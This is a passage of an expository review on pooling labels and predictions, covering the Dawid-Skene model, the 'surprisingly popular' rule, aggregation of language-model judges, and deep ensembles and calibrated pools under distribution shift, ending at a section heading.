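The model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that every rater has a table of error rates. For example, a rater who sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant might call 95% of malignant lesions malignant, but also 30% of benign ones. The table records both rates, which make this rater's "benign" stronger evidence than their "malignant".

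Let π_k be the share of items whose true label is k, and let θ_j(y | k) be the probability that rater j answers y when the true label is k. The probability of all the answers to one item is then

Σ_k π_k × θ_1(y_1 | k) × θ_2(y_2 | k) × …

The manual for Stan, a statistics program, gives the same formula and traces it to the 1979 paper. If we knew the tables, we could work out the labels, and if we knew the labels, we could work out the tables. The method starts from a rough guess at the labels, often the majority vote, and alternates between two steps, which the documentation of Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a program for pooling crowd labels, also describes:

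- Estimate each rater's table by counting how often the rater gave each answer to items with each label.
- Use the tables to calculate, for every item, how probable each label is.

An item that is malignant with 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a malignant item and 0.3 of a benign one in the next count. The steps repeat until the figures converge. Dawid and Skene describe this procedure, the EM algorithm, as "slow but sure".

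Suppose A, B and C label the same 1,000 lesions, half of them malignant. A is right 90% of the time and B and C 70% of the time, but nobody knows this. Each is equally accurate on benign and malignant lesions, so one accuracy figure can replace each rater's table. If they err independently, all three should agree on 450 lesions. A should disagree with both of the others on 130, and B and C should each do so on 210.

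| | A's estimated accuracy | B's and C's estimated accuracy | Probability that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, from the majority vote | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| After one round | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| Settled | 90% | 70% | 62% |

At the start, A agrees with the majority on 870 lesions, and B and C on 790 each. The odds that A is right when alone are therefore (0.87/0.13) × (0.21/0.79)² = 0.47, a probability of 32%. The method then counts A's lone verdicts as partly right, which lowers its accuracy estimates for B and C and so makes A's lone verdicts more credible. On the seventh pass the probability exceeds one half, and the method starts to overrule the majority on those 130 lesions. It ends with 90.0% of the lesions labelled correctly, compared with 86.8% for the majority vote. In this example its final labels all match A's, so it has found the best single member without being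 given any correct labels.

The example works because it satisfies the model's two main assumptions. The raters err independently once the true label is fixed, which is why the formula multiplies their probabilities, and each rater's error rates are the same on every item. The model also relies on the majority to determine which label is which, because if we swap the two labels everywhere and rewrite the tables to match, the answers are as probable as before. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to language-model judges, chooses between the two versions by their agreement with the majority vote. *AGORA* (2026) points out that where quality is a matter of degree, as with grades from 1 to 5, a true class is only an approximation.

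### When raters share a mistake

Suppose three of seven raters learned from the same faulty guide and always give identical answers, which are right 60% of the time. The other four err independently and are each right 80% of the time.

| | True accuracy | Estimate at the start | Settled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters with the faulty guide | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| Four independent raters | 80% | 72% | 56% |

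The three identical raters are in the majority whenever at least one other rater agrees with them, which happens 84% of the time. The method therefore gives each of them a weight of log(0.835/0.165) = 1.62, for a total of 4.9, while the four independent raters total 3.9. From then on, the three identical raters decide every label. Under the independence assumption, three raters who always agree must almost never be wrong, so the model estimates their accuracy as perfect. The final labels are 60% correct, compared with 76% for a plain majority vote.

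The result is the same whether the three share a faulty guide, copy from each other or collude. An estimate of exactly 100% is an unreliable warning sign. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which introduces a software package for such models, notes that the EM algorithm often produces implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1, including in the 1979 paper. Partly for this reason, the package uses a Bayesian method to estimate the rates. This method would lower the 100% estimate slightly, but the three would still rank first.

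Knowing every rater's true error rates does not solve the problem either. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct an example with three raters, two of whom give the same answer about 93% of the time whatever the true label is. On one item these two disagree, and the third rater votes for label 1. A rule that uses the correct error rates but assumes independence gives label 1 a probability of 96.8%. The true probability is 3.8%, because that particular split is 25 times as likely when the label is 0 as when it is 1. They also prove that such errors can persist however large the panel is, even if every member is better than chance. On a fixed share of items the whole panel shifts to the wrong answer together, and a rule that assumes independence treats this as overwhelming evidence.

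Methods exist for annotators who collude in arbitrary ways, but Balasubramanian and colleagues note that those works assume some known labels.

### Hard items and careless raters

Suppose five raters are each right on 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, and one item in five is hard. Each is then right 80% of the time overall. If the model uses 80% as their accuracy on every item, it gives a unanimous verdict a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The true figure is 3.2%, and on hard items alone it is 88%. Uneven difficulty violates both assumptions because it makes errors cluster on the same items, as Eckhardt and Lee described for software.

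Some models estimate item difficulty along with rater skill. In GLAD, one of the crowdsourcing models that Balasubramanian and colleagues review, the probability of a right answer to a two-way question is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the rater's skill and β measures how easy the item is. As β approaches zero, even a skilled rater's accuracy falls toward chance. Because β is always positive, the formula cannot represent an item that misleads skilled raters into doing worse than chance, as unfamiliar items can.

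Careless raters cause less trouble than colluding ones, provided they are careless independently. With two labels, a rater's weight is log(αβ/((1 − α)(1 − β))), where α is now the rater's accuracy on items with label 1 and β the accuracy on items with label 0. Someone who answers "benign" (label 0) 90% of the time without looking has α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, so their weight is zero. A rater who is reliably wrong gets a negative weight, which makes their answers useful as evidence for the opposite label.

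A plain vote has no such defence. If three careful raters with 90% accuracy vote alongside four who answer by coin toss, the majority is right 86% of the time, while the three alone would be right 97% of the time. MACE, another model in the same review, is designed for such raters. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true label or answers from a fixed habit, regardless of the item.

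Carelessness is common enough to matter. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) recruited 401 people online to predict election results, and 92 failed quality checks set in advance.

### When only a minority knows the answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of what share of others will give each answer. The rule then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than was predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect to be outvoted, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them.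 The average predicted share for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual share, so the rule picks "no". Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, the rule can be applied to a single question.

The proof uses two possible worlds, one in which the answer is yes and one in which it is no. Respondents know how people would vote in each world but not which world is real, so their predictions of the vote lie between the two vote shares. If the right answer is more popular in the real world than it would be in the other, the average prediction of its share must be lower than its actual share. This holds even if the right answer is in the minority in both worlds.

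Prelec and colleagues use two invented cases to show why confidence is not enough to identify the right answer. The respondents in both cases are ideal reasoners, and the votes and confidence levels are identical, but the right answers are opposite. The table also gives the average of the predictions.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters and of no voters | 67% and 83% | 67% and 83% |
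| Yes share predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes share predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no (right) | yes (right) |

They tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items. Students judged statements about state capitals, online workers answered general-knowledge questions, 25 dermatologists classified pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and art professionals and students guessed whether artworks cost more than $30,000. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

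The people in the art study shared a bias toward low prices. Everyone knows that expensive pieces are rare, so most people guess low when they are unsure, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once per person. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

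The size of these gains depends on the choice of questions. The rule cut errors by 48% on statements about state capitals, all of which named the state's most populous city and so could mislead anyone who assumed the largest city was the capital. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers picked questions so that the majority in a pilot was wrong on about half of them, but errors fell by only 14%. Respondents mostly predicted that answers would split evenly, and the rule rarely departs from the majority when predictions are close to even.

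Forecasts are a harder test because nobody yet knows the outcome. *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) tested the rule on a season of American football. When applied to people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, the rule made 170 right predictions out of 256, slightly fewer than a majority vote of the same people. The paper originally credited it with 174 and reported that it beat every alternative, but Lee and colleagues later published a corrigendum attributing the higher count to a coding error.

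Rutchick and colleagues then ran three studies with their analysis plans fixed in advance, and also measured expertise with a quiz. The table gives the share of correct predictions, with the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight for comparison.

| Predictions pooled | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
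| The same games, top fifth on the quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US elections in 2018, all respondents | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same elections, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| The same elections, top scorers on the quiz | 79.5% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule did slightly better than majority vote among people who had proved their knowledge and slightly worse among those who had only claimed it. Among the football experts, its advantage was 2.5 games out of 216, with a tie counting as half. One likely reason the differences are small is that few people have decisive private knowledge about an upcoming game, the way some do about Harrisburg.

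Prelec and colleagues say the rule finds the best answer given the evidence people hold, so it can't help if that evidence is misleading. It also relies on honest predictions, but a respondent who wants an option to win can predict a very low share for it. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) develops a related method for voters who care about the outcome. The second question becomes impractical when people rank many options. With five options, they would have to predict the shares of 120 possible orders, so *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) uses partial votes and partial predictions instead.

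### Items on which people legitimately differ

No test settles whether a comment is toxic, whereas a biopsy can settle whether a lesion is malignant. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, note that two trained coders with the same written instructions will label some texts differently because they resolve ambiguous cases differently. The same coder would probably change some labels a year later.

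The Dawid-Skene model treats all such differences as error. Suppose 100 raters, each with an estimated accuracy of 60%, split 60 to 40 on whether a joke is offensive. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the model puts the odds for "offensive" at 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, even though two in five raters hold the opposite view. Adding raters only makes the majority label more certain. Raters who consistently apply a minority standard also get a low estimated accuracy, which reduces their weight on every other item. Keeping the split as 60% and 40% avoids both problems.

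Hidden splits among annotators also affect how we read the accuracy of a pool of models. For a test of toxicity ratings, Balasubramanian and colleagues grouped comments into four bands by the share of human annotators who had called them toxic, and drew 1,000 comments from each band. Half of the comments came from the two middle bands, where between 25% and 75% of annotators had said toxic. The researchers labelled a comment toxic if at least half of its annotators had said so. Their best pooling rule matched the human majority on 79% of comments, including many where a few different annotators could have reversed the label.

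Even when an item has a right answer, its label is sometimes wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used machine-learning test sets that found errors in at least 3.3% of labels on average.

### Estimating the reliability of language models without labels

Rozza and colleagues' pool reached 76.9% accuracy with weights from a simplified Dawid-Skene model, which estimates one reliability figure per model instead of a full table of error rates. Using labelled questions to set the weights brought no measurable benefit on these questions. The same rule then gave 76.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance once they allowed for refitting. Most of the gain over a plain vote came from the third of questions on which some model had the right answer but that answer was not the single most common one. The weighted pool answered 56% of those correctly, compared with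 6% for the majority vote.

The estimates can also fail completely. Rozza and colleagues repeated the test on all 84 pools of three models, using a variant that counted a model's eight sampled answers as one piece of evidence. In 58 of those pools, the method estimated that the models were mostly wrong, gave them negative weights and averaged 15.8% accuracy. With one answer per model from the full pool, they found that a solution with only about 9% accuracy fitted the data better than the solution with 72%, so a good fit does not show that the labels are accurate.

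Checking how often a pool's result matched the most common answer could detect most of the collapsed pools without labels. The collapsed pools matched it on 17% of questions on average, and the others on 67%. Flagging every pool below 40% caught 54 of the 58 collapsed pools and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 26. This check assumes that the most common answer is usually right, so it would be least reliable on unfamiliar questions that mislead most of the models.

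The independence assumption fails for language models too. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than they would have if their errors were independent, by 10.3 percentage points for models from the same family and 11.6 points for models from different families. Choosing models from different families therefore did not reduce shared errors in this pool. Rozza and colleagues tried to correct for the dependence by adding a "lure" to each question, a wrong answer that could attract several models at once, but this correction lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

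Balasubramanian and colleagues had more success with a model that includes a term for every pair of judges, which measures how strongly the two tend to vote alike. If these terms are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with the weights adjusted for redundancy. If they differ, a pair's agreement is also evidence about the label. With six language models as judges and 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items for fitting, the version with differing terms was more accurate than a weighted vote, scoring 90% instead of 82% on the relevance of search passages, 79% instead of 72% on toxicity, and 68% instead of 61% on detecting faulty summaries. All of these questions had two possible answers, while most of Rozza and colleagues' had four, which may partly explain the different outcomes. On one of Kohli's datasets, where the judges' errors were strongly correlated, the ordinary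 Dawid-Skene method did worse than a majority vote.

Ai and colleagues adapted the surprisingly popular rule to language models. They predict the other models' answers from how often the models' answers have occurred together on other questions, rather than asking a model for the prediction. In Rozza and colleagues' comparison, this rule scored 69.1%, compared with 63.0% for the majority vote and 72.3% for the Dawid-Skene weights, all using one answer per model. Balasubramanian and colleagues warn that such statistics can be brittle under distribution shift, because a change in the mix of easy and hard items changes how often the models agree.

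A few human labels can replace some of these assumptions. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a language model fails at a task from a small set of answers checked by people and a much larger set graded only by one AI judge. The human labels set limits on the judge's two error rates, and the larger set narrows the estimate within those limits. Because a judge is rarely equally reliable on all answers, they also group the answers by the judge's stated confidence and estimate separate error rates for each group. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both sets must contain answers from the same model to the same kind of prompt, so a new model or a new kind of prompt requires new human labels.

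## Experiments on image classifiers under controlled shifts

Blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label, so researchers can test image classifiers on shifted inputs without collecting new human labels. They can measure how a pool's accuracy and confidence change as pictures become less like the training images, and compare the pool with single networks on the same pictures.

### How researchers shift a test set

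Most of these experiments train networks on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and then test them on other pictures from the same categories. The test pictures come from three kinds of source:

- New pictures that researchers gathered by repeating the original procedure. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are test sets of this kind, and networks do worse on them than on the original test pictures.
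- Pictures from somewhere else. CINIC-10 has the categories of CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet.
- Original test pictures that software has corrupted with blur, noise, fog and the like, usually at five strengths.

Only the corrupted images have a severity scale. For the other images, researchers usually measure the shift by how much a single network's accuracy drops.

### Deep ensembles on corrupted images

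In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) corrupted test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, at five strengths each. They compared a single network with several methods meant to make its confidence more reliable, including a deep ensemble of ten networks and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on uncorrupted images held back from training.

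Every method lost accuracy as the corruption grew, but the ensembles remained the most accurate. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted predictions into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table shows this average gap in percentage points. The median is the value for a typical corrupted test set, and a quarter of the test sets had a gap above the upper quartile.

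| | Single network | Single network, temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 5.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling works about as well as an ensemble on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images but much worse on badly corrupted ones, because the temperature that suits familiar images is too low for images the network gets wrong far more often. The ensemble's confidence also becomes less reliable as the corruption worsens, but more slowly. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, did better, though five networks gave most of the gain.

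The ranking did not hold on every dataset. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a Bayesian method with the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits performed best under large shifts. On ad-click data with some entries randomly replaced, temperature scaling made the probabilities worse than those of the unadjusted network. The ensemble's median calibration gap on this data was 10.0 points, no better than the single network's 9.7, although its probabilities were more accurate overall.

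An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one network, which alone might explain its advantage. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by training single networks with twice as many filters per layer. On medium and large shifts, these wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals, which suggested that the ensemble's advantage came from combining different networks.

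### How much uncertainty comes from disagreement

The usual explanation was that training data make the members' predictions similar on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, so under a shift the members would disagree more and their average would become less confident. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts.

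Let a network give probability p_i to category i, and define its uncertainty as

U = 1 − Σ p_i²

U is zero when the network puts all its probability on one category, and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. For the average of several networks,

ensemble uncertainty = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the categories. Suppose two networks choose between two categories. If one gives 90% to "cat" and the other gives 90% to "dog", each has an uncertainty of 0.18 and their disagreement is 0.32, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.50. If both give 50% to each category, the ensemble's uncertainty is again 0.50, but none of it comes from disagreement.

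Abe and colleagues trained five copies of each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and of three designs on ImageNet. They tested the resulting 13 ensembles on re-collected, differently sourced and corrupted images. Disagreement rose on shifted images, as earlier studies had found. But it was nearly the same on familiar and shifted images when they compared images on which the members were equally uncertain on average. The differences were at most a few percentage points, or too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that unfamiliarity itself does not make the networks diverge.

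Disagreement rose because the shifted test set contains more images that each network is unsure about on its own, and networks disagree more on such images whichever test set they come from. Anyone who uses disagreement as a warning sign should therefore check that it adds information beyond the members' own uncertainty. Exact Bayesian inference, which weighs every model that could explain the data, did show extra disagreement on shifted inputs in a case simple enough to calculate. Deep ensembles are often described as an approximation to it, but they lacked this useful property here.

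Disagreement measures an improvement that a larger network can also provide. Under squared error, disagreement on an image equals the improvement from averaging, as the identity for averaged scores implies. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had the same overall squared error. The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single small network on largely the same images. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on re-collected ones, about as high as between two equally good ensembles.

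### Familiar accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Earlier researchers plotted many single networks' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on familiar ones, and found that the points lie close to a straight line. A network that does better on familiar images therefore usually does better on shifted images too, by a predictable amount. Researchers call a network effectively robust only if it is more accurate on shifted images than the line predicts.

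Suppose the line predicts that a single network with 93% accuracy on familiar images will get 78% on shifted ones, and that a network with 95% will get 82%. An ensemble that raises familiar accuracy from 93% to 95% and shifted accuracy from 78% to 82% gains four points under the shift. But it is no more robust than expected, because the line predicts the same shifted accuracy for a single network with 95% familiar accuracy.

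Abe and colleagues found this pattern when they compared ensembles of four with single networks (137 on CIFAR-10, of 32 designs, and 78 on ImageNet). The lines fitted to single networks and to ensembles had coefficients within 1% of each other. Ensembles also showed no advantage in squared error, in the probability given to the right category, or in a calibration measure based on squared gaps. Ensembles that mixed four designs with similar accuracy on familiar images did not rise above the line either.

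This seems to conflict with the result from Ovadia and colleagues, whose wider networks did not match their ensemble. But Ovadia and colleagues doubled the network's width, while Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network that already performed equally well on familiar images. Doubling the number of filters roughly quadruples the parameters, so the wider network was still much smaller than ten copies of the original, and it may not have performed as well as the ensemble on familiar images. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network as good as an ensemble can be difficult. For someone who cannot easily improve their network design, training five copies remains a dependable way to gain accuracy on both familiar and shifted images.

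Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, fitted simple classifiers to the internal features of trained networks and tested them on shifted image tasks. Combined features from several randomly initialised networks gave much better results than features from one large network with more parameters. This is consistent with Abe and colleagues' findings, because a classifier fitted to all the features can pick out the useful ones, while an ensemble only averages finished predictions. Averaging may therefore leave some of the networks' useful information unused.

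### Whether misleading cues cancel

One argument for pooling is that it should help most under a shift. Suppose five networks learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds. One relies on the water in the background, another on the colour of the sky, a third on the size of the bird. If the new pictures break these links one at a time, each network fails on different pictures and the pooled answer stays right. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason for using ensembles as the baseline in its collection of real-world prediction tasks. It argues that each member may have learned different misleading cues, so their effects partly cancel.

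Their weather data give the argument some support. They trained ten models on measurements from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and tested them on snowy and polar climates from mid-May to early July. For temperature, pooling lowered the typical error by 5% on familiar data (from 1.60 to 1.52 degrees) and by 9% on shifted data (from 2.60 to 2.37 degrees). For precipitation type, pooling raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.2% on familiar data and from 44.5% to 46.7% on shifted data. The gain was larger in percentage points under the shift, but pooling removed a slightly smaller share of the errors there.

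Averaging removes individual error of every kind, so these figures do not show that misleading cues in particular cancelled. The models were pools of decision trees, which may behave differently from neural networks. For image networks, accuracy on shifted images follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on familiar images. Ensembles would lie above that line if misleading cues cancelled mainly under a shift. They do not, which is evidence against a large effect.

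Networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures, may learn the same cues. Training often favours the simplest pattern that predicts the label. If that pattern is water in the background, all five networks will probably use it and make the same errors as a result.

As a remedy, training the members to disagree worked for most ensembles of small networks but few ensembles of large ones. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with four methods that reward or penalise disagreement during training. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and left 29% with no detectable change. On ImageNet, a standard ensemble of three networks classified 71.5% of images correctly, and the strongest reward for disagreement lowered this to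 70.2%. The pattern was the same on re-collected CIFAR-10 images.

This happens because large networks are already right and confident on most images. If three networks all give the right category a probability of 99%, they can disagree more only if at least one of them moves away from the right answer. A reward for disagreement would help if it affected only the test images that the ensemble gets wrong, but those images can't be identified during training. Abe and colleagues found that a standard ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which disagreement rose.

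They also built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks, some mixing designs and others using only one. Mixed ensembles did slightly better than single-design ones whose members were equally good. Using better members helped far more, even though the best networks gave very similar predictions whatever their design.

### Pooling a standard model with a robust one

A more targeted approach is to include a model trained to ignore a particular cue. Such robust models usually do better than standard ones on shifted data and worse on familiar data. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model with a robust one. They applied temperature scaling to both on familiar data and then averaged their probabilities, without using any shifted data.

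Their analysis explains when this should work. Assume that the standard model uses a misleading cue such as the background and the robust model uses a reliable one such as the bird's shape. Assume also that, once the true label is fixed, the two models' outputs are independent. If all categories are equally common and both models are calibrated, Bayes' rule gives

P(label | both outputs) ∝ P(label | standard output) × P(label | robust output)

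Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best possible combination on familiar data is a plain sum of the models' log scores. (In the experiments, averaging the probabilities worked slightly more reliably under a shift.)

For a photograph of a bird in front of a forest, the robust model gives "waterbird" a probability of 70%, and the standard model gives "landbird" 90%. The log-odds of "waterbird", log(p/(1 − p)), are 0.85 for the robust model and −2.20 for the standard one, where a positive number favours "waterbird". They add up to −1.35, so the pool answers "landbird". The table shows how good that answer is when the relationship between background and bird type changes.

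| Background in the new pictures | Standard model | Pool | Correct log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as in training | −2.20 | −1.35 | −1.35 | "Landbird", the likelier answer |
| Both cues half as informative | −2.20 | −1.35 | −0.67 | "Landbird", the likelier answer |
| Cue missing, so the standard model is neutral | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | "Waterbird", the likelier answer |
| Cue reversed | −2.20 | −1.35 | 3.04 | "Landbird", though "waterbird" is 95% likely |

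When both cues weaken equally, the pool is overconfident but still picks the likelier answer, because halving a score does not change its sign. When the misleading cue is missing, the standard model contributes nothing and the pool follows the robust model. Kumar and colleagues prove that the pool is at least as accurate as either model in both cases and any mixture of them.

When the cue is reversed, the pool is less accurate than the robust model but more accurate than the standard one. The pool's answer differs from the robust model's only when the standard model ranks another answer higher. Under reversal, that higher ranking is evidence against the answer, so the change is always for the worse. By the same reasoning, the pool improves on the standard model whenever their answers differ.

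The favourable cases depend on strong assumptions. If the background cue alone weakens to a quarter of its strength, the correct log-odds in the example are 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30, which favours "waterbird", but the pool still outputs "landbird". A real network may also give a confident answer without its usual cue.

The experiments nevertheless followed the predictions closely. Eleven tests used natural shifts, such as from satellite data outside Africa to data from Africa, or from black bears and sloth bears to brown bears and polar bears. In the other three, the researchers' data contained a misleading cue. Accuracy for those three tests is measured on the group of items where each model did worst, and the pool's accuracy on them is derived from its averages over all 14 tests.

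| | Familiar data, natural shifts | Shifted data, natural shifts | Shifted data, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% | 60.9% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% | 83.2% |
| Calibrated pool | 90.3% | 74.5% | about 75% |

On natural shifts, the pool matched or beat both of its members in 10 of 11 tests, a much stronger result than beating the average member. When a cue was reversed, the pool scored about eight points below the robust model. A user who knows that a cue has reversed would do better to use the robust model alone.

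On the four natural shifts for which the figures allow a direct comparison, a pool of two standard models was on average only 0.7 points more accurate on shifted data than a single standard model, while the mixed pool was 4.2 points more accurate. Most of the mixed pool's gain came from including a robust model, which alone was 3.4 points more accurate than the single standard model. This fits the results on ordinary ensembles. Members that rely on the same cue cannot correct each other's errors, so correcting them requires a member trained in a different way.

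Calibrating on familiar data helped in this study, even though the calibration did not carry over to shifted data, as Ovadia and colleagues had also found. After temperature scaling, the standard model's average calibration gap was 1.6 points on familiar data and 11.3 on shifted data. But scaling also stops an overconfident model from dominating the average. When the inputs shifted from sketches to photographs, a plain average of probabilities was right 78.7% of the time, and an average of calibrated probabilities was right 86.1% of the time.

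The more confident model was still not always the more accurate one. On the African satellite data, the standard model had 72% confidence and 56% accuracy, while the robust model had 66% confidence and 60% accuracy. The pool reached 61% accuracy, so its success there cannot be due to the more accurate model being more confident overall.

Choosing the weights by accuracy on familiar data gave worse results on shifted data than either calibration or a plain average. Across all 14 tests, accuracy on shifted data was 72.1% with the tuned weights, 73.1% with a plain average and 74.7% with the calibrated pool. One of the reversed-cue tests, on toxic comments, shows why. The standard model was more accurate on familiar comments (92.8% to 86.3%), so tuning favoured it. On shifted comments, the tuned pool scored 60.3%, while a plain average scored 76.0%.

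### Whether errors overlap more on stranger images

Vision researchers use error consistency to measure how much two observers err on the same images. It compares how often the observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If two observers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 68% of images. If the actual figure is 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. For two equally accurate observers, error consistency equals error correlation.

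Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, studied 65 distortions that varied in kind and strength. For each one, four people sorted pictures into 16 categories. Blur and contrast settings have no common scale, so the researchers ranked the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. They also measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong category.

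On moderately degraded images, people tended to fail on the same pictures, whatever the distortion. For two distortions, low contrast and a filter that keeps only fine detail, this overlap rose slightly as accuracy fell. People also often chose the same wrong category, apparently because a mild distortion can make an ambiguous picture look like something else. On severely degraded images, people agreed less on the wrong category, and their errors overlapped less except under low contrast. When images were so degraded that people could only guess, little agreement remained.

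A vote among people may therefore be more misleading when pictures are moderately degraded than when they are severely degraded. Under moderate degradation, accuracy is still fairly high, but a wrong answer is more likely to get several votes. On severely degraded pictures, fewer voters know the right answer, but their wrong answers vary more, so they are less likely to agree on one.

People's errors overlapped more with those of other people than with those of almost any model. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately degraded images, but less human-like errors on severely degraded ones. Models trained on both images and text were the most human-like overall. On some severely blurred images, the error consistency between people and convolutional networks was close to zero, so the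 two would make nearly independent errors in a pool. But the networks were also usually wrong on these images, so including them would add little.

Such comparisons with people don't measure how much two models' errors overlap, which is what matters for a pool of models. The closest evidence comes from the many ensembles that Abe and colleagues built in 2023, where stronger networks made increasingly similar predictions even when their designs differed. A pool of the best available networks therefore has little disagreement to draw on.

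### Networks trained on web data

In the older experiments, researchers trained networks on image collections whose contents they knew. Many current networks are trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the standard corruptions are therefore no longer out-of-distribution for these networks. A pool that does well on these corruptions may have been trained on similar images.

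One experiment used six unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from smaller pictures used as tiles or covering it with unrelated image patches. A large web-trained network, choosing among 16 categories, correctly classified 99.8% of undistorted images but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the patch-covered images. After training on the same distortions, it reached 80.6% and 67.4% respectively, so the distorted images still contained enough information to classify many of them.

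Two findings bear on pooling, although the study tested only single models. The accuracy of nine web-trained networks varied much more on the new distortions (a standard deviation of about 27 points) than on older test sets (about 10 points). Equal weights are riskier when members differ that much, and accuracy on familiar test sets is little help in choosing the best one. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most distortions, but error consistency between people and models ranged only from 0 to 0.4. The more accurate models did not make more human-like errors, so a person may still correctly classify images that a strong model gets wrong.

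### Limits of the comparison with language models

A straight line fitted to image networks cannot predict how much accuracy a panel of language models will lose on unfamiliar questions. Most of the results in this section concern classifiers that choose from a fixed list of categories, which open-ended answers don't have. Rewording a question can also change the right answer, whereas blurring a picture doesn't change its label. The members of a language-model panel also differ in skill much more than those of a deep ensemble.

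Misleading cues are also a problem in text. Two of the three reversed-cue tests by Kumar and colleagues used text. In one, words such as "no" and "never" usually signalled a contradiction between two sentences in the training data, but that link did not hold in the shifted data. The standard model's accuracy on the worst-affected group was 65.5%, compared with 77.4% for the robust model.

Remedies that work on images may be harder to transfer to language modelling, or next-word prediction. Yunis trained networks to represent images differently from one another. Combining their features worked substantially better on shifted image tasks than combining those of randomly initialised networks. In language modelling, Yunis tried many versions of this method and three other ways of making ensemble members differ. None detectably improved predictions on unfamiliar text over an ensemble whose members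 differed only in their random starting values.

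## Tests of disagreement as a warning sign

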